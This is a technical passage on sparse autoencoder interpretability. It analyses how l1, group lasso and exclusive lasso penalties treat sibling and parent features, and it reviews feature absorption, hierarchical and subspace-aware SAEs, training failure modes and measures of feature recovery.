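Suppose a group has two siblings, dog and cat, and no parent, and each token contains exactly one of them. If we rotate both atoms by the same angle within their plane, they still reconstruct every token, but most tokens now need both atoms. After a 45-degree rotation, for example, a dog token has a coefficient of 0.71 on each atom.

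| Sibling atoms | l1 | Group lasso | Exclusive lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| True axes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turned by 10° | 1.16 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Turned by 45° | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |

The group lasso depends only on the Euclidean length of the group's code, which stays the same when perpendicular atoms rotate together in their plane. It determines the plane that the siblings span but not the atoms within it. The exclusive lasso and l1 both determine the atoms. With one group, the exclusive lasso is the square of the l1 penalty on each token, so its steeper rise in the table is mostly due to how λ is scaled.

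If codes must be non-negative, all three penalties are lowest on the true axes. On the axes turned by 45 degrees, a cat token needs coefficients of 0.71 and −0.71, and most SAEs can't produce the negative one. Two non-negative latents can reconstruct both siblings only if their atoms lie on the true axes or further apart. Turning each atom outward by 10 degrees raises the penalty to 1.23 under l1, 1.06 under the group lasso and 1.52 under the exclusive lasso.

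A single spare latent restores the group lasso's ambiguity. If a third atom points opposite to the second turned atom, cat tokens can have a positive coefficient on it, and the group lasso penalty is 1 again. SAEs usually have many spare latents, so non-negativity does little to prevent this ambiguity.

### Absorbing the parent

With a parent added, a token of species i has activation x_i = p + r_i. This is the earlier animal example with the species part raised from 0.75 to 1. The parent latent has its own group, and the species latents share another.

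| What the child atom points along | l1 | Group lasso | Exclusive lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_i (separate) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5·p + r_i (half absorbed) | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.5 |
| p + r_i (fully absorbed) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The group lasso gives the same penalties as l1 here because no group has more than one active latent. Chanin and colleagues list the group lasso as a promising remedy for absorption, but with this grouping it would make no difference.

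The exclusive lasso gives the separate and absorbed dictionaries the same penalty. When each group has at most one active latent, the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients. For perpendicular atoms, that sum equals the squared length of the activation, by Pythagoras' theorem. The two penalties are therefore equal regardless of the relative strengths of parent and child.

The exclusive lasso penalty is lowest for a third dictionary, which splits the parent's contribution evenly between the parent latent and the child latent. The parent latent then fires at 0.5 on "dog" and at 1 on "creature". This improves on l1, under which the parent latent would not fire on "dog". But the dog atom still has a cosine of 0.45 with the parent direction, so its direction is wrong even though both latents fire on the right tokens.

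The result depends on keeping the atoms at unit length. If the child atom can grow as it absorbs the parent, as in Chanin and colleagues' proof, its coefficient stays at 1 and both the l1 and exclusive lasso penalties fall from 2 to 1. The exclusive lasso penalty is then lowest at full absorption. A researcher who doesn't normalize the decoder would therefore lose the benefit.

Variation in strength also reduces the difference between the penalties. Suppose parent and child strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2. The codes stay exact and non-negative as long as the child atom includes at most 0.67 of p for each unit of r_i. The l1 penalty is lowest at that limit, while the exclusive lasso penalty is lowest at 0.49. If the strengths range from 0.5 to 1.5, the limit drops to 0.33. The exclusive lasso penalty would then be lowest at 0.46, but that exceeds the limit, so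 both penalties select the same dictionary.

### Letting the parent vector move

Now suppose every animal token names exactly one listed species and the strengths are fixed. Because of the shift ambiguity, the parent's part can then be any vector q, and the child's part is x_i − q.

The l1 penalty for a token is |q| + |x_i − q|, where the bars mean length. The path from zero to x_i through q is at least as long as the direct path, so the penalty is at least |x_i|. Setting q = 0 reaches this minimum for every species at once. This removes the parent atom, and each species atom then represents the whole activation.

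The exclusive lasso squares the two lengths, so its average cost is

|q|² + average of |x_i − q|²

The first term pulls q towards zero and the second pulls it towards m, the mean of the x_i. The minimum is at q = m/2, where the penalty is the average of |x_i|² minus |m|²/2. With four equally common species, the average of |x_i|² is 2 and |m|² is 1.25, so the penalty is 1.375. On each token, the parent latent has a coefficient of 0.56 and the child latent has a coefficient of 1.03.

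This parent atom points along p plus a quarter of each species direction, and its cosine with p is 0.89. The dictionary with this atom has a lower penalty than the half-absorbed one (1.5) because the parent can also represent the average of the four species parts, which they all share.

A parent latent fires often, so a researcher might reduce its penalty to protect it from absorption. With a weight of w on the parent's term, the best q becomes m/(1 + w). A weight of 0.1 gives a q of 0.91 times the family mean, and q approaches the full mean as w approaches 0. This removes the half of the mean that the ordinary exclusive lasso left in the children, but the mixture of species remains.

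The mean also depends on how common each species is. Suppose 70% of the animal tokens are dogs and the other three species make up 10% each. The "animal" atom then has a cosine of 0.81 with p and 0.57 with r_dog, compared with 0.89 and 0.22 when the species are equally common. An SAE trained on pet forums and one trained on farming manuals would learn different "animal" atoms, even if the network represented animals the same way in both datasets.

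A free parent is even less reliable under l1, where the best q is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations. In the 70% example, that point is the dog activation itself, so the "animal" atom would be a dog atom and the dog latent would never fire.

Putting the parent in the same group as its children undoes the benefit of the exclusive lasso. The penalty becomes (|q| + |x_i − q|)², the square of the l1 penalty, and its minimum is again at q = 0. It is 4 for separate atoms and 2 for absorbed atoms. The effect on the group lasso is the opposite. With the parent in the group, the group lasso penalty is the square root of |q|² + |x_i − q|². Its minimum is 1.17, at the same half-mean that minimizes the exclusive lasso when the parent is outside the group. Anyone comparing the two penalties therefore needs to know whether the parent latent was in the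 group.

### Composite atoms

Two sibling groups can also be active together without a parent. For example, each token might contain one of three colours and one of three shapes, with all nine combinations equally common. A dictionary could have six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine composite atoms, one for each combination, such as "red circle". A single composite atom reconstructs its token with a coefficient of 1.41.

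| Dictionary | l1 | Exclusive lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate atoms | 2 | 2 |
| Six atoms after the best shift | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Nine composite atoms | 1.41 | 2 |
| Six atoms with a free decoder bias | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| Nine composite atoms with a free decoder bias | 1.15 | 1.33 |

The l1 penalty is lower for composites, with or without a bias. The exclusive lasso penalty is the same for the two original dictionaries, again because colour and shape are perpendicular, so the sum of their squared coefficients equals the composite's squared coefficient.

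The separate atoms can break this tie because the shift ambiguity also applies between colours and shapes, and the composites have no equivalent shift. The best shift lowers the exclusive lasso penalty for the separate atoms to 1.67, which is lower than for the composites. The "red" atom then includes some of every shape and a negative amount of the other colours, and its cosine with the true red direction is 0.91.

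Most SAEs also have a decoder bias, an unpenalized fixed vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. When both dictionaries use it to subtract the mean activation, the penalty is the same for both, at 1.33, and dictionary size may determine which one the SAE learns. Representing ten colours and ten shapes takes either 20 separate atoms or 100 composites, so an SAE with fewer than 100 latents can't hold all the composites.

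In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the l1 penalty by training SAEs. Their data had two sets of two features, with exactly one feature from each set in every input. A small network compressed these inputs to two dimensions, placing the two features of each set in opposite directions. They trained SAEs with unit-length atoms on the compressed activations. In the first experiment, where the two active features always had equal strength, four of five SAEs found only composites and one found a single true feature. Changing the learning rate or the weight on the penalty didn't reliably help the SAEs find the true features.

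They found that the SAEs learned composites more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently. They had expected the problem to ease, because the inputs then no longer lie on four lines. The result is consistent with the l1 penalty, which averages 1.00 with the true atoms and 0.94 with the composites if the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the SAE's training data contain no information about the basis the experimenters had chosen. The objection is strongest when the strengths are equal, because every input is then a multiple of one of four vectors, and a dictionary with one atom for each vector describes the inputs perfectly well. Anders and colleagues had partly anticipated this by adding inputs with only one active feature.

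Even when such inputs made up 75% of the data, many SAEs still learned composites. The l1 penalty can't fully explain that result, because with uniform strengths it now averages 0.63 for the true atoms and 0.77 for the composites. Training probably settled on a dictionary that did not have the lowest penalty.

Anders and colleagues also tried penalizing atoms for pointing in similar directions, but this did not help. The composites in this experiment are the true atoms turned by 45 degrees, so the angles between them are the same as those between the true atoms. The exclusive lasso would also fail to distinguish the two dictionaries if opposite atoms shared a group, because the penalty would equal the sum of the squared strengths for both.

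### Absorption in trained SAEs

Chanin and colleagues provide most of the evidence on absorption in language models. They test whether a latent that seems to detect a token's first letter misses some of the tokens it should detect. Their measure has three steps:

1. Find the latent, or small set of latents, that best detects a given first letter.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but a linear probe correctly identifies the letter.
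3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's spelling of the token. Count the token as absorbed if one latent contributes far more than any other and its atom points slightly towards the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B. The rate rose as SAEs became wider or used fewer active latents per token. Absorption also appeared in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, whether those SAEs used an l1 penalty or kept the k largest coefficients.

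The rates are probably too low because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the child feature fire without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent fired at only 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. A similar toy SAE that kept only the largest coefficients, with no l1 term, also absorbed the parent. In such an SAE, merging two features frees a place in the code for another feature.

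Real absorbing atoms look quite different from the ones in the tables above. The latent for "short" in Gemma-2-2B has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much along the probe direction. In the simple model of one parent and one child, a cosine of 0.12 means the part specific to the word is about eight times as large as the first-letter part.

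With these proportions, absorption lowers the l1 penalty from 9.27 to 8.33, a drop nearly equal to the first-letter latent's entire contribution. The exclusive lasso penalty is 69.4 with either separate or fully absorbed atoms and 68.9 at the halfway point. This difference is less than 1% of the total penalty, so noise or the details of training could easily outweigh it. The exclusive lasso therefore removes the pressure towards full absorption but only weakly favours the halfway point.

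Removing that pressure may not be enough to undo existing absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchical features produce absorption patterns that are partial minima of the training loss. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss, though changing both might. In the paper's example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to the remaining three dog breeds. The theorem defines a parent as active exactly when at least one child is, so it covers the case where the siblings are exhaustive.

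One architecture with a one-per-group rule had less absorption than a standard SAE at every width reported, and its absorption increased more slowly with width. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each general latent its own small set of specific latents and kept only the largest one in each set. They trained this architecture on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and measured absorption with the first-letter test from *SAEBench*.

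The one-per-group rule may not be the cause of the reduced absorption. The specific latents can fire only when their general latent does, so the general latent can't go silent while its children are active. Muchane and colleagues also added a loss term for how well the general latents reconstruct the activation on their own. In the animal example with equally common species, the single atom that reconstructs the activations best is the family mean, so this term rewards a parent that carries the shared part. Both design choices should reduce absorption even if several siblings could fire at once.

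### Collapse onto the parent

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues derive an exact condition for children to collapse onto their parent. They call this collapse absorption, although the term usually means nearly the reverse.

Their activations have the form k·v + α times the sum of the active r_i, where v is the parent direction and k is the number of active children. Each child contributes its own copy of the parent. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active latent, so it depends on how many latents fire but not on how strongly. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of coding such an activation:

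- Child coding uses one atom for each v + α·r_i. Reconstruction is exact, k latents fire, and the cost is λk.
- Parent coding uses v alone, with a coefficient of k. It loses every species part, for an error of α²k, and one latent fires, for a total cost of α²k + λ.

Parent coding is cheaper when λ is above

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With two active children the threshold is 2α², with three it is 1.5α², and it approaches α² as k grows. With one active child it is infinite. Both codes then use a single latent, and parent coding has the extra error, so it can't win. (A large enough λ can still silence every latent. With one active child, that happens once λ exceeds 1 + α².)

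Mutual exclusivity therefore rules out collapse in this comparison, but it doesn't preserve a separate parent atom. The child atoms here are v + α·r_i, the fully absorbed atoms of the earlier tables. When only one child is active, they need one latent, whereas separate parent and child atoms need two, so mutual exclusivity strongly favors absorption in the usual sense.

Separate atoms do not minimize this loss for any k. Exact reconstruction with v and the r_i takes k + 1 latents, compared with k for child coding. Dropping each r_i removes λ from the loss and adds an error of α², so the loss is lowest when either all of them or none are dropped.

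Forcing the parent atom to stay in the dictionary changes the threshold. Zhang and colleagues consider a Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct activations using only its first few latents, and suppose this makes its first atom equal v. Each r_i then fires only if the error it removes, α², exceeds λ. The threshold is α² for every k, so an exclusive child can now end up represented by its parent alone. Protecting a parent from absorption can therefore make its rarer or weaker children more likely to collapse if the sparsity penalty is high.

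Zhang and colleagues checked the threshold on 30 combinations of family size and α², with 20,000 synthetic activations for each. They measured the point at which parent coding had the lower penalty on half of the activations with at least two active children, and it was always within 5.3% of the prediction. This mainly confirms the algebra, because the check compares the same two penalty formulas on random samples. In a harder test, they trained SAEs that keep the k largest coefficients, and these switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 combinations. The other four combinations all had families of 16 children, and there the SAEs kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the children.

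They then looked for the same pattern in public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model from EleutherAI. They took families of words from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns by kind. For each family, they measured how closely the SAE's atoms matched the family's shared direction and subtracted the average match for the individual children. The theory predicts a smaller gap in families with a higher threshold.

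| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 used to develop the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| New families (75 at layer 6, 41 at layer 11) | −0.605 | −0.914 |

These are rank correlations after controlling for family size. Zhang and colleagues fixed the measure before scoring the new families. They also replaced each family's children with words from other families, and none of 500 shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer. The result therefore depends on real families, though the shuffled words did not match the originals in frequency or similarity of spelling.

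It is less clear that the correlations test the threshold. Each family member is a single-token word, which normally names only one child, so k is 1 and the predicted threshold is infinite for every family. Zhang and colleagues get a finite threshold by replacing k, the number of active children, with family size, which they describe as a modelling choice. Once they control for family size, the threshold varies only with α², the spread of the words around their shared direction. The shared direction of a tightly clustered family may simply be easier for an SAE to learn, whatever the penalty.

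An earlier version of the test failed. Zhang and colleagues had committed in advance to measuring how often the same latent was the strongest across a family's words, and to accepting only a correlation of −0.6 or below. They found +0.41. They attribute this mostly to small families, in which one latent is more likely to be the strongest for many of the words by chance. After they corrected for this, the correlation was close to zero, which still didn't support the theory.

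Their intervention also does not settle the parent's role. Adding a family's shared direction to the activations at layer 6 raised the model's score for the parent category by a median of 0.0523, and adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount. Random directions had almost no effect. Both the shared and child directions evidently contain something the model uses to recognize the category, as we would also expect if the child atoms had absorbed the parent.

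## Building exclusivity into a sparse autoencoder

A penalty can favour the right dictionary and still fail in training, because an SAE's encoder computes the code of each activation in a single pass instead of searching for the best one. Sibling features therefore compete only if the encoder has some way to compare them.

### Choices before training

The first choice is between a soft penalty, which shrinks the winning sibling's activation, and a hard top-1 rule, which can never represent two siblings at once. The two can also be combined. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained SAEs on image embeddings, kept the k largest activations, and added an l1 penalty on the rest. They scored each latent by how similar the images that activated it most strongly were to each other. The average score rose in all 18 combinations of image model, dataset and k,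 with almost no change in reconstruction. The largest gain was from 0.346 to 0.474. Their SAEs had no sibling groups, but the same penalty could be applied to the siblings that a top-1 rule discards, without directly shrinking the winner.

The parent latent belongs outside the group. If a top-1 rule included it, "animal" and "dog" could not both fire on a dog token, which would build absorption into the architecture. A stricter option is a gate that lets a child fire only when its parent does, but if the parent misses a token, all of its children miss it too. The gate also makes activation coverage perfect by design, so the coverage criterion discussed in *Tree SAE* is no longer evidence of a parent-child relation.

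A gate can switch the child on and off, or it can also scale the child's strength with the parent's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer both versions in their synthetic data, and they justify scaling on the grounds that a breed feature should fire more strongly when "dog" does. Scaling removes one source of variation in the ratio of child to parent strength, and that variation makes the parent direction identifiable.

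A group must also allow every child to be inactive while the parent is active, because a word like "creature" can activate the parent without naming a species. A top-1 rule with no cutoff always selects a child, even when all the scores are noise. If the scores are independent Gaussian noise, the largest of 16 averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the largest of 64 about 2.3, so larger groups need a higher cutoff.

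Group size also affects capacity. If a family has 50 species and its group has 16 latents, each latent has to cover about three species. An atom equally close to three perpendicular species directions has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it misses two-thirds of the squared length of the species part. If a group has too many latents, one species may split across several of them, or some latents may never win.

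Training must prevent the SAE from lowering the penalty simply by rescaling. The SAE can double every atom and halve every coefficient without changing the reconstruction, which halves the l1 penalty and cuts the exclusive lasso penalty to a quarter. Jacquier and colleagues prevent this by holding each atom at unit length throughout training. Multiplying each coefficient by its atom's length inside the penalty also works.

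Atom length also affects the hard rule. Suppose the dog atom has length 2 and coefficient 1, and the cat atom has length 1 and coefficient 1.5. The dog atom contributes more to the reconstruction, but a rule that compares coefficients keeps the cat atom.

### Why a single pass makes competition difficult

A standard encoder computes each latent's value from its own weighted sum of the activation's entries, without using the other latents' values. A negative weight along a sibling's direction can still suppress a latent when that sibling is present.

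This works for two siblings but not for three. With two perpendicular atoms, the cat latent can subtract dog's correlation from its own, which leaves a positive value exactly when cat is stronger. With three, suppose the correlations are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 2 for horse. Subtracting both of the others leaves cat at −1 and the other two lower still, so no latent in the group is active. Subtracting half of each instead leaves cat at 1, which is right. But if dog is 3, cat is 2 and horse is 0, the same weights leave cat at 0.5 even though dog is stronger.

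No single set of weights handles every case. If horse is absent and dog is slightly stronger than cat, the weights must subtract nearly all of dog's correlation from cat's to keep cat inactive. But they can subtract only about half of each sibling's correlation if cat is to stay active when it is the strongest of three nearly equal features. Cat should be compared with its strongest sibling, which requires a maximum, and a weighted sum can't compute one.

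Adding an exclusive lasso penalty to the loss doesn't remove this limit, because training can only adjust the weights, which are the same for every token. The limit matters much more when sibling atoms overlap. It matters little if siblings exclude each other and their atoms are perpendicular, since the cat atom's correlation with a dog token is then already close to zero.

A top-1 rule adds the missing comparison. The encoder computes all the scores in a group, finds the largest and sets the others to zero. The exclusive lasso's exact shrinkage step could make a softer comparison, because it uses all of a group's scores to set one threshold. Neither step corrects for overlap with atoms in other groups. If a colour atom overlaps with the cat atom, the colour can raise cat's score above dog's.

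### One child per parent: the hierarchical SAE

The hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues combines a gate with a top-1 rule. It is based on the account of categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). Park and Veitch worked on both papers.

In this account, a category such as "dog" has two parts. One is a direction that indicates whether the concept is present. The other is a low-dimensional subspace containing one point for each breed. These points are the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or pyramid. As in the animal example, the vector for "corgi" is the sum of a parent part and a breed-specific part. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the polytope as typically a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis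 of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) summarizes the other half of the account, that hierarchy corresponds to perpendicular directions.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for languages. The vectors for the Germanic languages form a simplex roughly perpendicular to the direction for the Germanic family. The simplex itself is weak evidence, because almost any handful of points in a space with thousands of dimensions forms one. The distances between the languages are more informative. They partly follow linguistic similarity, so the siblings in this data are not equally far apart.

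The polytope account doesn't by itself imply a one-child rule, because a point inside the polytope is a mixture of several children. Muchane and colleagues also assume that each token lies at a corner.

Their SAE processes an activation in five steps:

1. The top-level encoder scores every parent latent and keeps the 32 largest.
2. For each active parent, a matrix belonging to that parent maps the activation to a small subspace. It has 4 dimensions when the parent has 16 children and 8 when it has 64.
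3. A small SAE in that subspace scores the children and keeps only the largest.
4. A second matrix maps the winning child's contribution back to full size.
5. The decoder adds up the contributions of all the active parents and their winning children.

The top-1 rule is important because the subspace is small. Sixteen directions in four dimensions can't all be perpendicular, and at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.45 or more in absolute value. Several children will therefore often score well on the same token, and the rule keeps only the highest-scoring one. The pseudocode omits this step, so the equation is the better guide for reimplementing the model.

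The rule always keeps one child, but that child's value can be close to zero. In one run on Gemma's output word vectors, the parent latent for "king" fired at 0.53 on the word "Queen", while the child the rule kept had a value of −0.0009. The group of children was effectively inactive, although the rule was not designed to produce this.

The loss has four terms:

- the squared error of the full reconstruction;
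- 0.1 times the squared error when the parents reconstruct the activation alone;
- 0.1 times a penalty on overlap between one parent's encoder direction and another parent's atom;
- 0.001 times an l1 penalty.

The paper's text describes an l1 penalty on latents outside the top k, but its pseudocode applies the penalty to the values the SAE keeps, so only the pseudocode version shrinks those values.

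### What the Gemma experiments found

Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAE on a billion Gemma-2-2B activations from Wikipedia articles in many languages and compared it with a standard SAE that also kept 32 latents. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed the activations better at every size. With 64 children per parent, it matched a standard SAE that needs four times as much computation. They show these results, and those for absorption, in graphs without a table of values.

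Better reconstruction is unsurprising because a hierarchical code has up to 64 nonzero coefficients, one for each of 32 parents and one for each winning child, whereas the baseline has 32. A fairer baseline would keep 64 latents, though a child takes fewer bits to specify than an ordinary latent because it is one of only 16 or 64 siblings.

To test interpretability, Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. For each pair of languages, they counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two sets of eight, so a lower count means that the languages share more latents. For English and French, the count fell from 9.77 with the standard SAE to 8.45 with the hierarchical one, which means the two languages shared about 3.8 of the eight latents instead of 3.1. Across all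 six language pairs, the count fell by 14% to 20%.

None of these results isolates the effect of the one-child rule. The ablations remove the overlap penalty, the l1 penalty or both, but every version still keeps one child per parent. Muchane and colleagues judged the ablations by eye, looking at output word vectors, and concluded that neither penalty was necessary for an interpretable hierarchy. A direct test would let each parent keep two children while holding the total number of active latents nearly the same. For example, 21 parents with two children each would give 63 active latents, compared with 64 in the original.

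The learned children also suggest that the rule does not select for exclusive concepts. One parent latent, for question words, has children for "what", "where" and "who", which exclude each other. But another, for airports, has children for US airports, the word "airport" and airport size. A sentence about the size of a US airport involves at least two of these, so the rule has to discard at least one.

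Park and colleagues' perpendicular directions depend on a special way of measuring angles. In practice, this means rescaling the space so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Muchane and colleagues found no coherent features on Gemma's output word vectors without this rescaling. But they trained their main models on layer activations with ordinary Euclidean distance, so the polytope account supports those models less directly.

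### Competing image regions: S2AE

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) add an exclusive penalty to an SAE in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, and call the result S2AE. The penalty makes regions of an image compete with each other, so it does not test competition between sibling concepts.

They trained the SAE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images and text. The SAE has 114,688 latents and keeps at most 256 per token. They divide each image into 20 regions, based on the distance between patches and how strongly the model's attention links them. For each latent, the first penalty takes the Euclidean length of its activity in each region, adds these lengths over the regions and squares the total. The second penalty, the group term, adds up the same lengths without squaring, to encourage patches in the same region to share a few latents.

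Both penalties use on-off values instead of activation strengths. Suppose the dog latent fires on nine patches in each of two regions. Its vector of on-off values has length 3 in each region, so the exclusive penalty is (3 + 3)², or 36. If it fires on 18 patches in a single region, the penalty is 18. The penalty therefore discourages the latent from firing on two dogs in different parts of a picture.

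S2AE's penalty does not discourage the dog and cat latents from firing on the same patches. If both fire on the same nine patches, each adds 9, for a total of 18. The total is also 18 if each fires on nine patches in a different region. Because the penalty has no cross term linking the two latents, S2AE's results are not evidence about sibling exclusivity.

S2AE does improve the match between latents and image regions. Liao and colleagues measure the overlap between the patches where a latent fires and the region that fits them best, with 1 meaning a perfect match. At layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The SAE used about 180 to 215 active latents instead of 256, and explained variance stayed above 0.99. But the regions in this measure come from the same clustering method as the regions in the penalty, so the SAE was partly trained to score well on it.

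A separate ablation shows which penalty is responsible.

| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement between patches in a region |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive term produces all of the gain in overlap. It also more than halves the extent to which patches in the same region activate the same latents. Adding the group term restores some of this agreement, but the SAE with both penalties still has less of it than the SAE with neither.

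A measure that doesn't depend on the clustering gives a more mixed result. Liao and colleagues used another model to score how similar each latent's top image patches are. At layer 15, the score rose from 0.492 to 0.518 for latents that respond to both images and text, but fell from 0.479 to 0.441 for latents that respond only to images. The share of image-only latents also grew, from 27% to 58%. Weighted by these shares, the average score fell from about 0.49 to 0.47. The weighted average rose clearly at layer 5 and fell slightly at layers 10 and 20.

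The penalty uses on-off values, so it doesn't depend on how strongly a latent fires. This is meant to prevent shrinkage, but probably does so only in part. During training, Liao and colleagues pass the gradient straight through the on-off step to the activation, so each update still pushes active values down.

### When a family is better treated as one subspace

Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders (SASA) are based on the opposite assumption, that the members of a family belong together. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) describes an SAE whose latents are divided into blocks. The SAE ranks the blocks by the Euclidean length of their values and keeps the strongest ones whole. Blocks compete with one another, but latents within a block do not. In the main experiment on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, each block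 has six latents, and 20 of the 4,096 blocks are active on each token. A further penalty reduces the number of dimensions a block uses when it doesn't need all six.

The argument for blocks is strongest for concepts that vary continuously. Suppose a concept's values fill a circle. An SAE that allows only one non-negative latent at a time needs 32 atoms to reconstruct every point to within 10% of its length, and 63 to get within 5%. A two-dimensional block reconstructs them all exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that if the code may use only fewer atoms at once than the concept has dimensions, the number of atoms needed grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks.

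They also prove that an l1 penalty favours adding atoms inside a subspace that the existing atoms span. The proof assumes that the concept's values fill a sphere, and it doesn't cover SAEs that keep only the k largest coefficients.

SASA was compared on GPT-2 with three standard kinds of SAE with the same number of atoms and active latents. The table shows the best of the three standard SAEs on each measure.

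| Measure | Best standard SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption in ten concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Full absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Predicting which family member is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting when a unit fires from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Language-model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |

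The ten families include animals, colours and weekdays. The family absorption score treats a whole SASA block as one unit but scores standard latents individually, so some of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. With blocks of two latents instead of six, SASA's score rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best standard SAE. The other two comparisons that favour SASA are fairer, because the first-letter test scores individual latents for every model and the member test allows up to six latents per model.

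The member result shows that a block contains information about which animal is present, but it doesn't provide a "dog" latent. SASA has the same rotation ambiguity as the group lasso, and Dalili and Mahdavi list finding meaningful axes within a block as future work.

A block is therefore the better choice when intermediate values are common or when the arrangement of the members matters. Age suits a block because in Mistral-7B, another language model, activations for different ages lie along a curve, and moving an activation along it makes "senior" a more likely prediction than "child". Months are a borderline case. They form a ring in calendar order, but twelve competing atoms could represent them exactly and would lose only the explicit representation of their circular order.

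Competing latents make more sense when the members form separate clusters with little between them, and when the researcher wants to detect or remove one member without affecting the others. They also scale better to large families. Fifty perpendicular species directions need a block with 50 dimensions, whereas a top-1 rule can represent the same species with one active latent at a time. To check for clusters, a researcher can subtract the family mean from activations in context and see whether they gather around a few points or spread out between them.

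### Training failures and their signs

Dead siblings are latents that never win. A top-1 rule makes them likely because a losing latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and so cannot improve. A dead sibling's win count stays at zero, but so can a rare sibling's if the count covers too few tokens. If a parent fires on 0.1% of tokens and one child accounts for 1% of those, that child should win once per 100,000 tokens on average. It has a 5% chance of never winning in 300,000 tokens, so many rare children would look dead in a shorter count.

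A common remedy for inactive latents is an extra loss that trains them to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In their GPT-2 comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi apply it to latents that have been inactive for 100 training steps. Any soft penalty should also skip latents that are never selected. Jacquier and colleagues penalize only latents that made the top k at least once in the current batch, because a penalty on the others would push them towards zero with nothing to oppose it.

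The opposite failure is one latent that wins every token. An early lead can cause this, since the winner gets all the training and its atom drifts towards the family mean. The effective number of winners is 1 divided by the sum of the squared win shares. It is 4 when four siblings win equally often, and 1.06 when one of them wins 97% of the time. The number has to be compared with labelled data, because it should be only 1.9 in a group where 70% of the tokens are dogs and the other three species share the rest equally. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), where latents compete softly for shares of each input, includes a penalty on low variance to prevent a similar collapse.

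Refitting the winning coefficients without the penalty is an easy way to detect shrinkage. If they rise by a similar factor on most tokens, the penalty has shrunk them. With the exclusive lasso at λ = 1 and a single winner per group, they should double. If atom lengths are unconstrained, the decoder can compensate for the shrinkage by making its atoms longer, so steadily growing atoms are another sign.

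The hardest failure to detect is when two true concepts are forced into one latent, either because the group has too few latents or because the concepts occur together and the exclusivity rule keeps only one. In the first case, the latent's top examples fall into two sets, such as tokens about horses and tokens about donkeys. In the second, the examples may look consistent because each contains both concepts. Probes on the original activations can still detect both, and the SAE's reconstruction error will point towards the missing one. If training has already merged the two into a single atom, that error disappears on tokens that contain both concepts and appears on tokens that contain only one.

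## Testing whether exclusivity improved feature recovery

Papers on SAEs usually compare designs by reconstruction error at a given L0, the average number of active latents per token. A design with less error at the same L0 may still have worse features.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, an SAE whose atoms were the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE had a lower error of 2.73 even though its atoms were mixtures of features. They prove that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

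A lower L0 is no better as evidence of improved feature recovery, because absorption can also lower L0. In the animal example, the absorbed dictionary uses only one latent on a dog token, where the correct dictionary uses two.

### Measures of recovery

When the true features are known, the simplest measure is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. This is the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms and true features when they are paired one to one to make the total similarity as high as possible. If the species atoms in the animal example have fully absorbed the parent, each has a cosine of 0.6 with its own species direction. The parent atom matches its feature exactly, so the MCC is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4, or 0.70.

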